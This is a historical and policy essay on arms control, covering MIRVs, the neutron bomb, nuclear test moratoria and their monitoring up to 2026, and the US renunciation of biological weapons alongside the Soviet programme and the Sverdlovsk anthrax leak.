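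The SALT agreements of May 1972 capped the number of missile launchers on each side but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The Soviet Union flew its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them around 1975, so the American monopoly lasted about five years. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more, and the heaviest, the SS-18, eventually carried up to ten warheads. By the end of the decade, American officials feared that a fraction of the Soviet force could destroy most of the thousand Minuteman silos in a first strike.

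Henry Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser when the United States deployed MIRVs. In December 1974 he told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. His regret is good evidence that the government neglected the question, but it doesn't show that Moscow would have accepted a ban.

A stronger argument for waiting concerns the main public justification for MIRVs, which was that the United States needed many warheads to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In 1972 the two countries agreed to restrict those defences to two sites each, which removed most of that justification, but by then the United States had been deploying MIRVs for two years. If it had paused until the talks ended, officials could have made the decision knowing that Soviet defences would be limited. They might have gone ahead anyway, since MIRVs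 were also a cheap way to aim at more targets, and Soviet leaders wanted to close the gap with the United States.

By 1979 negotiators could only limit MIRVs, and they used flight tests to decide which missiles counted. Under the SALT II treaty, which the United States never ratified, once a missile had been tested with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whatever it actually carried.

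### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb is a small hydrogen weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. The US Army wanted it for short-range missiles and artillery in West Germany, where it could kill Soviet tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns. American designers had tested the principle in the 1960s, so a test ban could no longer have stopped the United States from acquiring the weapon.

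President Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb in April 1978, after protests in Europe and months of argument among the NATO allies. He said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union had offered to renounce the weapon jointly, but it would have given up little by doing so because NATO had fewer tanks to stop. It kept deploying new medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, and later in 1978 Carter approved production of some of the bomb's components.

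President Reagan ordered full production in August 1981, so Carter's deferral delayed assembly of the weapon by about three years. But the United States kept the finished warheads on its own territory and never stationed them in Europe. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had been willing to accept them only if another continental European country did too, and after the protests no government was eager to reopen the question. The army already had other nuclear weapons in Europe for use against tanks, so it lost relatively little by keeping these at home. The warheads were still in the United States in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush decided to eliminate all American nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missiles.

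## What did pauses in nuclear testing change?

The nuclear powers paused testing only after they had built the hydrogen bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped from late 1958 until September 1961, and the Soviet Union stopped alone from 1985 to 1987. All five of the older nuclear powers (these three, France and China) have had declared moratoria since 1996, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026).

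### Fallout and the Geneva experts

The American Bravo test of March 1954 dropped radioactive ash on Pacific islanders and on a Japanese fishing crew, one of whom died that September. Over the next few years, scientists found strontium-90 from the explosions in milk far from any test site. The body stores strontium-90 in bone. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a standstill in testing within weeks of Bravo, and by 1957 many voters in Britain, Japan and the United States wanted one too.

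The Soviet government announced a halt to its nuclear tests on 31 March 1958. It had just finished a series of tests and knew that a large American series was about to begin. President Eisenhower declined to join, but proposed that scientists from both blocs study whether a ban could be monitored. They met in Geneva that summer and designed a network of about 170 land-based monitoring posts and ten ships, which they thought could probably detect explosions as small as five kilotons, equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once treaty talks opened on 31 October, and Britain did the same. All three governments hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs just after it.

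The experts' agreement soon broke down. American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed, so many more ordinary earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, then calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavern might send out waves 300 times weaker. American negotiators wanted more inspections on Soviet soil to make up for this, but Soviet negotiators regarded inspectors as spies. In early 1960 the two sides came close to agreeing to ban everything except small underground tests. In May, however, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the matter collapsed.

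So the pause continued without a treaty. After 1959 the United States no longer promised not to test, because Eisenhower had declared it free to resume after giving notice. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

### The breakout of 1961

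In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare new tests. Andrei Sakharov argued in a note to him that resuming tests would only favour the United States, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The first bomb exploded on 1 September, and 58 more followed by early November. One yielded 50 megatons and remains the largest man-made explosion. Soviet laboratories had kept designing weapons throughout the pause and had almost three years of ideas to test.

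The counts below follow the figures that governments later published.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The pause probably did not reduce the number of explosions. If the first three nuclear powers had kept to their 1957 rate, they would have carried out 275 tests from 1958 to 1962. They carried out 362, because they rushed to test both before and after the pause. The comparison is rough, since the rate was rising anyway. But more than half the explosive power of all atmospheric tests in history came in the sixteen months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, so people did not escape the fallout either.

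The pause did help seismology, until then a small field. Arguments over how to detect nuclear tests embarrassed the US government into funding it, and in the early 1960s American scientists began installing about 120 standardised seismic stations around the world. Later test bans relied on the knowledge this work produced.

The United States was less ready to resume testing than the Soviet Union. It exploded a small device under the Nevada desert two weeks after the first Soviet test, but did not begin testing large weapons in the atmosphere until April 1962. Explaining the decision to resume atmospheric tests in a televised address that March, President Kennedy said that the Soviet series had not by itself given the Soviet Union superiority, but had given its laboratories data for a further series that might do so. He also said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

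Kennedy also rejected the idea of pausing while staying ready to test. He argued that a free country could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. His government had studied the idea and "found it impossible of execution". His argument had some merit in 1962, when weapons laboratories had few ways to check their work other than test explosions.

### Moving the tests underground

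The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev to try again to negotiate a test ban. Kennedy wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, Khrushchev offered three, and they settled the dispute by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could already detect those explosions from outside the other's borders. Underground tests stayed legal as long as their debris did not leave the country.

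The treaty did much to reduce fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963, at about 5 percent of the natural background, and had dropped to around a twentieth of that by the end of the century. Some of the decline would have followed any halt in testing, because old debris decays. France also kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had exploded more than a hundred bombs above ground in 1962 alone, exploded none there after the treaty. Without the treaty, they might still have moved many of the smaller tests underground, but probably not the multimegaton ones, which produced most of the fallout.

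The Partial Test Ban Treaty had little effect on weapons development. The United States carried out 683 tests from 1964 onward and the Soviet Union 494, each about twice as many as before. American designers developed the warheads for multiple-warhead missiles through underground tests. The treaty did make very large bombs awkward to test, and it ended experiments on how high-altitude explosions affect radar and incoming missiles, which mattered for designing missile defences.

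The partial ban may have postponed a complete one, because most people had objected to the fallout, and many lost interest once it was gone. The American military chiefs also made their support conditional on a vigorous underground programme, well-funded laboratories, better monitoring, and continued readiness to test in the atmosphere again. The last condition came directly from the experience of 1961, and to meet it the United States kept a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific for years afterwards.

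A further treaty in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. It was still held up in the US Senate under President Reagan, amid what Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* calls "arguments over Soviet cheating". Much of the dispute was about geology. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger on a seismograph than an American bomb of the same yield. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, and the treaty came into force two years later.

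### The Soviet pause of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, that it could not verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. Gorbachev extended the pause several times. The United States carried out 14 tests in 1986, while the Soviet Union carried out none. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and set off 23 explosions by the end of the year.

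The Soviet pause failed to persuade the United States to stop testing, but Gorbachev used it to make a concession that no Soviet leader had made before. In the summer of 1986 he let American seismologists, sent by a private environmental group, set up instruments near the test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet secrecy had been the standard objection to a complete test ban for almost thirty years, and the visit weakened that objection. Without that precedent, the 1988 measurements would have been harder to arrange, though Gorbachev was also becoming more open to inspections in missile talks at the time and might well have allowed the measurements anyway.

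### How the present pause began

Protests in Kazakhstan helped to end Soviet testing. The Semipalatinsk test site closed on 29 August 1991. The Soviet Union had carried out 456 tests there, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). That October, Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to all Soviet testing. The last Soviet test had taken place in 1990, and Russia has extended the pause ever since.

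Congress began the American pause in 1992 by attaching a nine-month halt in testing to a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. President George H. W. Bush, a Texan facing an election, signed the bill despite objecting to the halt. After the nine months, the law allowed up to fifteen tests, mainly to improve safety, and none after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton conducted none, so the last American test was on 23 September 1992. British testing ended too, because Britain had been using the American site in Nevada.

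Congress had in effect set a deadline for a treaty, and negotiators narrowly met it when the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September 1996. France and China waited to give up testing until they had what they wanted from it. France carried out its last six tests in the Pacific in 1995 and 1996, partly to gather data for computer models, and China tested until eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

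Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", of any size. The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, when opponents argued that nobody could verify compliance and that American weapons might deteriorate. Almost all other countries have ratified it, and Tonga became the 179th to do so in the summer of 2026.

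### Listening for explosions

The treaty's organisation, based in Vienna, runs the monitoring network even though the treaty has no legal force yet. The network is designed to have 321 stations, most of which now work. Seismometers record waves in the ground, underwater microphones monitor the oceans, infrasound sensors detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and filters trap radioactive particles and gases.

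An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. The proportions of fast compression waves and slower surface waves therefore differ, so analysts can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake. Radioactive xenon leaking from the ground can then confirm that the explosion was nuclear. Two weeks after North Korea's first test in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton, a station in northern Canada detected xenon.

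Baker found no known major failure by this network. That is a good record on known tests, but it would not include a hidden test that the network missed. The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and in many regions the network can detect smaller ones. Detection is less certain below one kiloton, and international inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty comes into force.

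### What replaced the explosions

American weapons laboratories accepted the halt in return for a large research programme, known as stockpile stewardship. Technicians take apart a sample of warheads every year to look for decay. In tunnels in Nevada, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, 192 lasers heat and crush tiny capsules of fusion fuel. Supercomputers combine the results with data from more than a thousand past explosions.

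The directors of the laboratories have certified every year since 1996 that the programme is meeting its aims, most recently on 22 September 2025, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Their budgets depend on the programme, but the laboratories would also gain work from a return to explosive testing and were the main opponents of a test ban before 1996, so their evidence deserves considerable weight.

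Stewardship also partly solved Kennedy's problem of idle scientists. The laboratories have kept their staff busy and the Nevada site open. Officials have generally estimated that a fully instrumented test would take two to three years to prepare, and a simple demonstration less than a year.

The programme makes the pause easier to accept, but it also limits what the pause achieves. Experienced nuclear powers can still make modest changes to designs they know, and the United States has rebuilt several types of warhead without nuclear tests. A halt to testing also does not cap the number of warheads, and China is quickly enlarging its arsenal.

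### Tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea

The pause in testing has constrained new nuclear powers more than established ones. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan did the same within three weeks. Both faced sanctions and then declared their own moratoria. India said that one of its devices was a hydrogen bomb, but foreign seismologists doubted the announced yield, and K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said in 2009 that the device had underperformed. India has not tested again, so its army cannot be sure that its largest bomb works. This is about the clearest sign that a moratorium can restrain a weapons programme, although India's leaders may have decided that smaller bombs were enough.

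North Korea was not restrained and tested six times between 2006 and 2017, with yields rising from below one kiloton to well over a hundred. Its tests show how useful testing is to a country still learning to build nuclear weapons, and that sanctions cannot stop a government willing to bear them.

Even so, Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, counts fewer than twelve tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. In *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future* (2026), he credits the decline to government decisions.

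### Why this pause lasted

Pausing tests was a much easier decision in the 1990s than in 1958. In 1958 designers were in the middle of fitting hydrogen bombs to missiles, and they learned things from each test that their generals badly wanted to know. By 1992 the American and Soviet programmes had mature weapons and more than 1,700 tests between them. They lost little by halting, and a halt made it harder for other countries to catch up. The United States also needed one for diplomatic reasons. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, American support for a test ban was crucial in 1995, when countries without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

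Better detection also helped. In 1961 the Soviet Union prepared dozens of nuclear tests, and Washington had no useful warning. Satellites now photograph the tunnels and drilling at test sites, so a government could hardly prepare that many tests in secret, although it might hide one very small test.

The present pause seems to have lasted less because the Cold War ended than because further tests are of little value to the countries that have done the most of them. Good relations helped to start the pause but have not been necessary to continue it. The first pause ended during the Berlin crisis, while the present one has so far continued through Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. If this explanation is right, the pause is in danger whenever one of the countries that have tested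 most comes to think that tests are worth more, or that a rival is gaining from them in secret.

### The dispute since 2023

Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in November 2023 but remains a signatory. President Putin said the withdrawal put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed but never ratified the treaty, and that Russia would test only if the United States did.

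On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that, because other countries were testing, he had told the Department of War to test American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The order was confusing because the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, runs nuclear tests, and some listeners thought Trump meant missiles (Lewis and Stein 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "noncritical explosions" of other weapon parts, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. NukeWatch's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that Putin still told officials to draft proposals for a possible Russian test. That autumn the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the CTBT, which it had never opposed before.

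In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had exploded a nuclear device at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling, the method Latter described in 1959 of using a cavern to weaken the seismic waves. The method works to some extent. When American scientists exploded a small bomb in a Mississippi salt cavern in 1966, the seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than normal.

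Officials put the Chinese explosion at ten tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That is about 1/1,500 of the Hiroshima bomb's yield and far below what the Vienna network can reliably identify. A station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart that day, but Floyd said their cause could not be determined from the data. The United States has also accused Russia of secret tests since 2019. Both countries deny the charges, and the public evidence is inconclusive in both cases.

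Supporters of resumption regard this as a repeat of 1961, with the United States keeping its word while others prepare to test. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, stresses an American statement that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in February that the United States was ready for low-yield tests. In August, he argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations for explosive tests, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

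Even if the accusations are true, the parallel with 1961 is weak. The Soviet series that year included dozens of large new designs, while an explosion of a few tons might help with a bomb's safety or the early stage of its detonation but could not show that a new hydrogen bomb works. An open American test would give Russia and China an excuse for larger ones. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) quotes specialists who expect other countries to follow and use the chance to catch up. China would have the most to learn, since it has declared 45 tests and the United States has conducted more than 1,000. Sakharov's 1961 objection to Soviet testing now applies to the United States, which has the most test data and would gain least if every country resumed.

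A less risky response is to improve detection. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed talks among the five powers on how to monitor tests of any size. On 30 September American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study how a decoupled test registers on instruments, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads. American and Chinese officials have also met quietly about the allegations. CNN reported in October that they had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, but Chinese officials denied having proposed any. Two days after that report, Yeaw told a meeting at the United Nations that the CTBT could not be verified at zero yield, and the American mission called the norm against testing "an illusion".

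In September, Russia's Foreign Ministry called American preparations for nuclear testing a threat to the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limiting arsenals in their joint statement. By early December 2026, no country had openly resumed explosive testing. The most recent undisputed nuclear explosion was North Korea's, in September 2017.

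## What did renouncing biological weapons achieve?

The United States gave up its arsenal of biological weapons, which are made to spread disease, whereas the nuclear powers stopped testing their weapons but kept them. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare, limited American research to defence, and asked the Department of Defense how to dispose of the existing stocks. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) set no conditions for the Soviet Union to meet. He also backed a British draft treaty against biological weapons, which only Canada had supported until then, according to his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969).

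The National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, issued the formal order. Its *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where officials needed it to plan defences. Nixon had not mentioned toxins, the poisons that living things produce. According to a document summary in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the New York Times soon reported that officials could not agree whether toxins were chemical or biological weapons. Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970.

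### Why Nixon gave them up

In the spring of 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. The government was under pressure at home and abroad over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* links Nixon's decision to that pressure. But the secret papers from the review are mostly about whether biological weapons were useful.

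In October the staff of the National Security Council concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine, and victims took time to fall ill. A government might not notice an attack for a while, and might never learn who was responsible. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union the weapons would probably be redundant, because both sides would be using nuclear ones. The staff thought weapons meant only to incapacitate would be useful mainly for striking first at a poorly equipped enemy who could not escalate.

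Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the arsenal. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued for it at the council's meeting on 18 November, according to minutes reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). He said that agents and delivery systems cost just $7 million a year and that nobody could check what the enemy had. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, he added, but reopening it would take two or three years if the government closed it.

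Wheeler was worried about breakout and, judging by his figures, had reason to be. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, replied that retaliating with disease would be slow in any case, because it would take perhaps two weeks for an attack to become apparent and two more for the response to take effect. Little disagreement remained by the time Wheeler said, later in the meeting, that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme.

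Laird also wanted to protect the country's chemical weapons, which he considered necessary to deter the Soviet Union. He complained at the meeting that people who opposed biological weapons also turned against chemical ones, and he wanted the government to stop treating the two as one subject. Giving up biological weapons would help protect the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more, and the United States kept that arsenal for another two decades.

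Outside experts supported the same conclusion. In July 1969 the Salk Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences brought together 29 experts, and the Salk Institute's president reported their views to Henry Kissinger (Slater 1969). The experts thought that a limited chemical deterrent in Europe might be reasonable, but that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. One of them, the former UN ambassador James Russell Wiggins, proposed that the United States unilaterally announce a ban.

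Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who co-chaired that meeting, also sent Kissinger a paper during the review. When Nixon announced the decision, Kissinger told Meselson by telephone that the paper had been useful and that working quietly had made it hard for opponents to mobilise. The scientists' influence is difficult to judge, since almost every government agency had reached the same view by October.

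Meselson explained his reasoning most clearly in his January 1970 paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* He argued that the United States was one of very few countries that could afford to fire enormous quantities of ordinary munitions, so a cheap weapon that covered large areas would help its poorer enemies more than it helped the United States. He added that a country without nuclear weapons might want toxins to kill whole populations. He thought the United States could best discourage this by not pioneering the technology and by letting outsiders see that its laboratories had stopped work on it. He quoted a Washington Post editorial saying that Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

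Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon's renunciation sent other countries a misleading message that biological weapons were not worth the trouble, when secret American trials had shown how many people they could kill. That may well have been part of the motive, but the message was not simply a bluff, because a weapon can kill a great many people and still be of little use to an army that has nuclear weapons. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, after acquiring the atomic bomb, though no treaty required it to.

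### From a renunciation to a treaty

Britain had proposed in 1969 to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because it thought governments would give up biological weapons more readily. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted to ban both together and suspected that a separate treaty would leave chemical weapons alone for years.

Nixon's decision allowed the United States to support the British draft. The council's staff had pointed out that the country could do so only if it confined its own work to defence. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint ban, and the two superpowers agreed on a text that summer. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

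During the 1969 review, some officials defended the chemical arsenal partly as a bargaining chip that the United States should not give up for nothing. The same argument applied to biological weapons, but giving them up did little to weaken the US negotiating position, as Moscow signed the treaty anyway. If the United States had kept its biological arsenal to bargain with, it might have demanded inspections in exchange. Moscow would almost certainly have refused, so the likely alternative was no treaty. Critics of a separate treaty for biological weapons were also partly right, because governments took another twenty years to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

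Under Article I of the biological convention, states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. The article also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. States had nine months to destroy any of these items they already held. The treaty does not explicitly ban use in war, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited, and it does not ban research.

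This wording avoids the weakness of the 1899 gas declaration, which covered shells but not cylinders. The convention applies to any agent a government holds for a hostile purpose, including agents nobody had thought of in 1972. But a government's purpose is much harder to check than its stock of shells. A laboratory growing a dangerous microbe for a vaccine can look very like one growing it for a weapon, and Nixon's own order had allowed some offensive research in the name of defence.

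The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other party or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union or any other permanent member could veto an investigation. The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators removed that provision. Philip Farley, of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had told the National Security Council in November 1969 that an inspection scheme would be difficult to devise. The United States accepted a treaty without one largely because it had already decided to give up the weapons regardless of what other countries did.

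### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The United States finished destroying its stocks in 1973 and converted most of its Pine Bluff factory and part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to civilian research. At about the same time, the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its own programme. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and around 1972 the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded its leaders that their military scientists were missing the new advances in genetics. They created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did weapons work under cover of pharmaceutical research. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

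The Soviet Union was a party to the convention and, with the United States and Britain, one of the three governments responsible for keeping its official copies.

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Workers at a military plant there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody had replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article suggested as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

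Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the military plant and asked for an explanation in March 1980, but it could not get investigators into the city. Western experts argued for more than a decade about which account was right. Meselson himself considered the meat story plausible in the 1980s.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city, and in 1994 they published their findings in *Science*. They interviewed victims' families, visited graves and worked out where people had been in the daytime. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. On Monday 2 April, most of them had been living or working in a narrow strip that ran from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in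 that direction that day. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever shops sold it. The study is strong evidence of an airborne leak, and it is more convincing because it contradicted its lead author's earlier view.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In 1992 he said publicly that military work had caused it, and he ordered an end to offensive biological research. That year Russia told the United Nations that an offensive programme begun by the Soviet Union in 1946 had continued until March 1992. In September it promised to let the United States and Britain visit its facilities. Inspectors saw several civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. The State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which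 Russia denies.

### Would an American programme have stopped the Soviet one?

Critics of the renunciation argue that the United States disarmed on trust and left its rival free to expand in secret for twenty years. The evidence supports them. In 1969 the staff of the National Security Council wrote that no nation was known to consider biological warfare important to its security. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, planned to tell the council that American knowledge of Soviet work was very limited. American officials did not know how large the Soviet programme was when they gave up their own, and they failed to notice how fast it grew afterwards. They learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

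It is much less likely that keeping the American programme would have prevented this. The United States ran an offensive programme from the Second World War until 1969, and the Soviet Union ran one throughout. If American weapons deterred Soviet research, they should have done so in those years. More American work would also have given Soviet weapons scientists a better argument for funding. But the Soviet leadership may have found the weapons more attractive once it could expect to be the only superpower with them, and too few of the relevant Soviet records are public to rule that out.

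The effect of the American renunciation is harder to judge because some people in the Soviet programme didn't believe it was real. Alibek wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a fraud. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation, including Pine Bluff and Fort Detrick, and the visit convinced him that the offensive programme had ended. His account is good evidence of what people inside Biopreparat believed, but their superiors had an obvious interest in telling them that the United States was cheating. Papers that Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, kept from the 1980s show that senior leaders knew their own programme violated the convention and discussed how to hide it from visitors. The papers don't show whether those leaders themselves believed that the United States was doing the same.

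The United States had given Soviet leaders some grounds for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA officer had kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's order to destroy them. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in 2000 that American intelligence agencies had also used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden biological programme. If he was right, the deception worked against the renunciation, which could influence Soviet leaders only if they believed it. But historians have not found proof that these reports reached the people who decided to expand the Soviet programme, or changed anyone's mind.

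The American government's reaction to Pasechnik's revelations is a better test of whether the renunciation was a mistake. By 1990 it knew that the Soviet Union had been cheating on a huge scale, but it did not restart its own offensive programme. Together with Britain, it pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private to close the Soviet programme, and later it spent more on vaccines and detection. Officials had judged in 1969 that they would not need these weapons even if an enemy had them, and their successors reached the same conclusion after learning of the Soviet programme.

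An unverified ban can therefore be worth having if a state would not want to match a cheating rival. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, but it could not have tolerated cheating on a weapon that gave the cheater a decisive advantage. Being wrong about Soviet compliance still mattered, because American spending on biological defence fell in the 1970s and nobody was preparing for the agents that Soviet scientists were developing. A state that signs such a treaty would be wise to plan its defences as if others were breaking it.

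The convention's wider effect is harder to measure. Supporters point out that almost every country has joined it and that no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres credits it with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years. But Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, when it had signed the convention but not ratified it, and South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s as a full member. Many other governments probably never wanted the weapons, for the reasons Nixon's advisers gave. The taboo does seem to force violators to hide their programmes, which limits what they can gain, since a secret weapon cannot deter anyone.

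### Attempts to add inspections

Iraq's case shows that inspectors can uncover a secret biological weapons program, but with difficulty. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers there than any normal treaty would provide. They still needed four years and a careful study of what Iraq had bought abroad before the government admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons.

That same year, members of the convention began negotiating a protocol on verification. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive occasional visits, and accept investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would not make cheating easier to detect and would expose defence secrets and drug companies' confidential information. In December the United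 States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement.

The American objection was reasonable for small programmes, since a few visits a year would probably have missed a single hidden laboratory. But an organisation as large as Biopreparat would have had to submit false declarations for dozens of sites and keep them consistent with what visitors saw and heard, which would have been much riskier than saying nothing. The United States also had secret work of its own to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, filled with harmless material, to understand the threat. American officials considered this defensive and therefore legal, under much the same reasoning as the exception in Nixon's order, though they would have been alarmed to find a Russian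 laboratory doing the same.

Governments did not return to verification in earnest until December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an American-led effort to verify compliance with the convention using AI, but did not explain how it would work.

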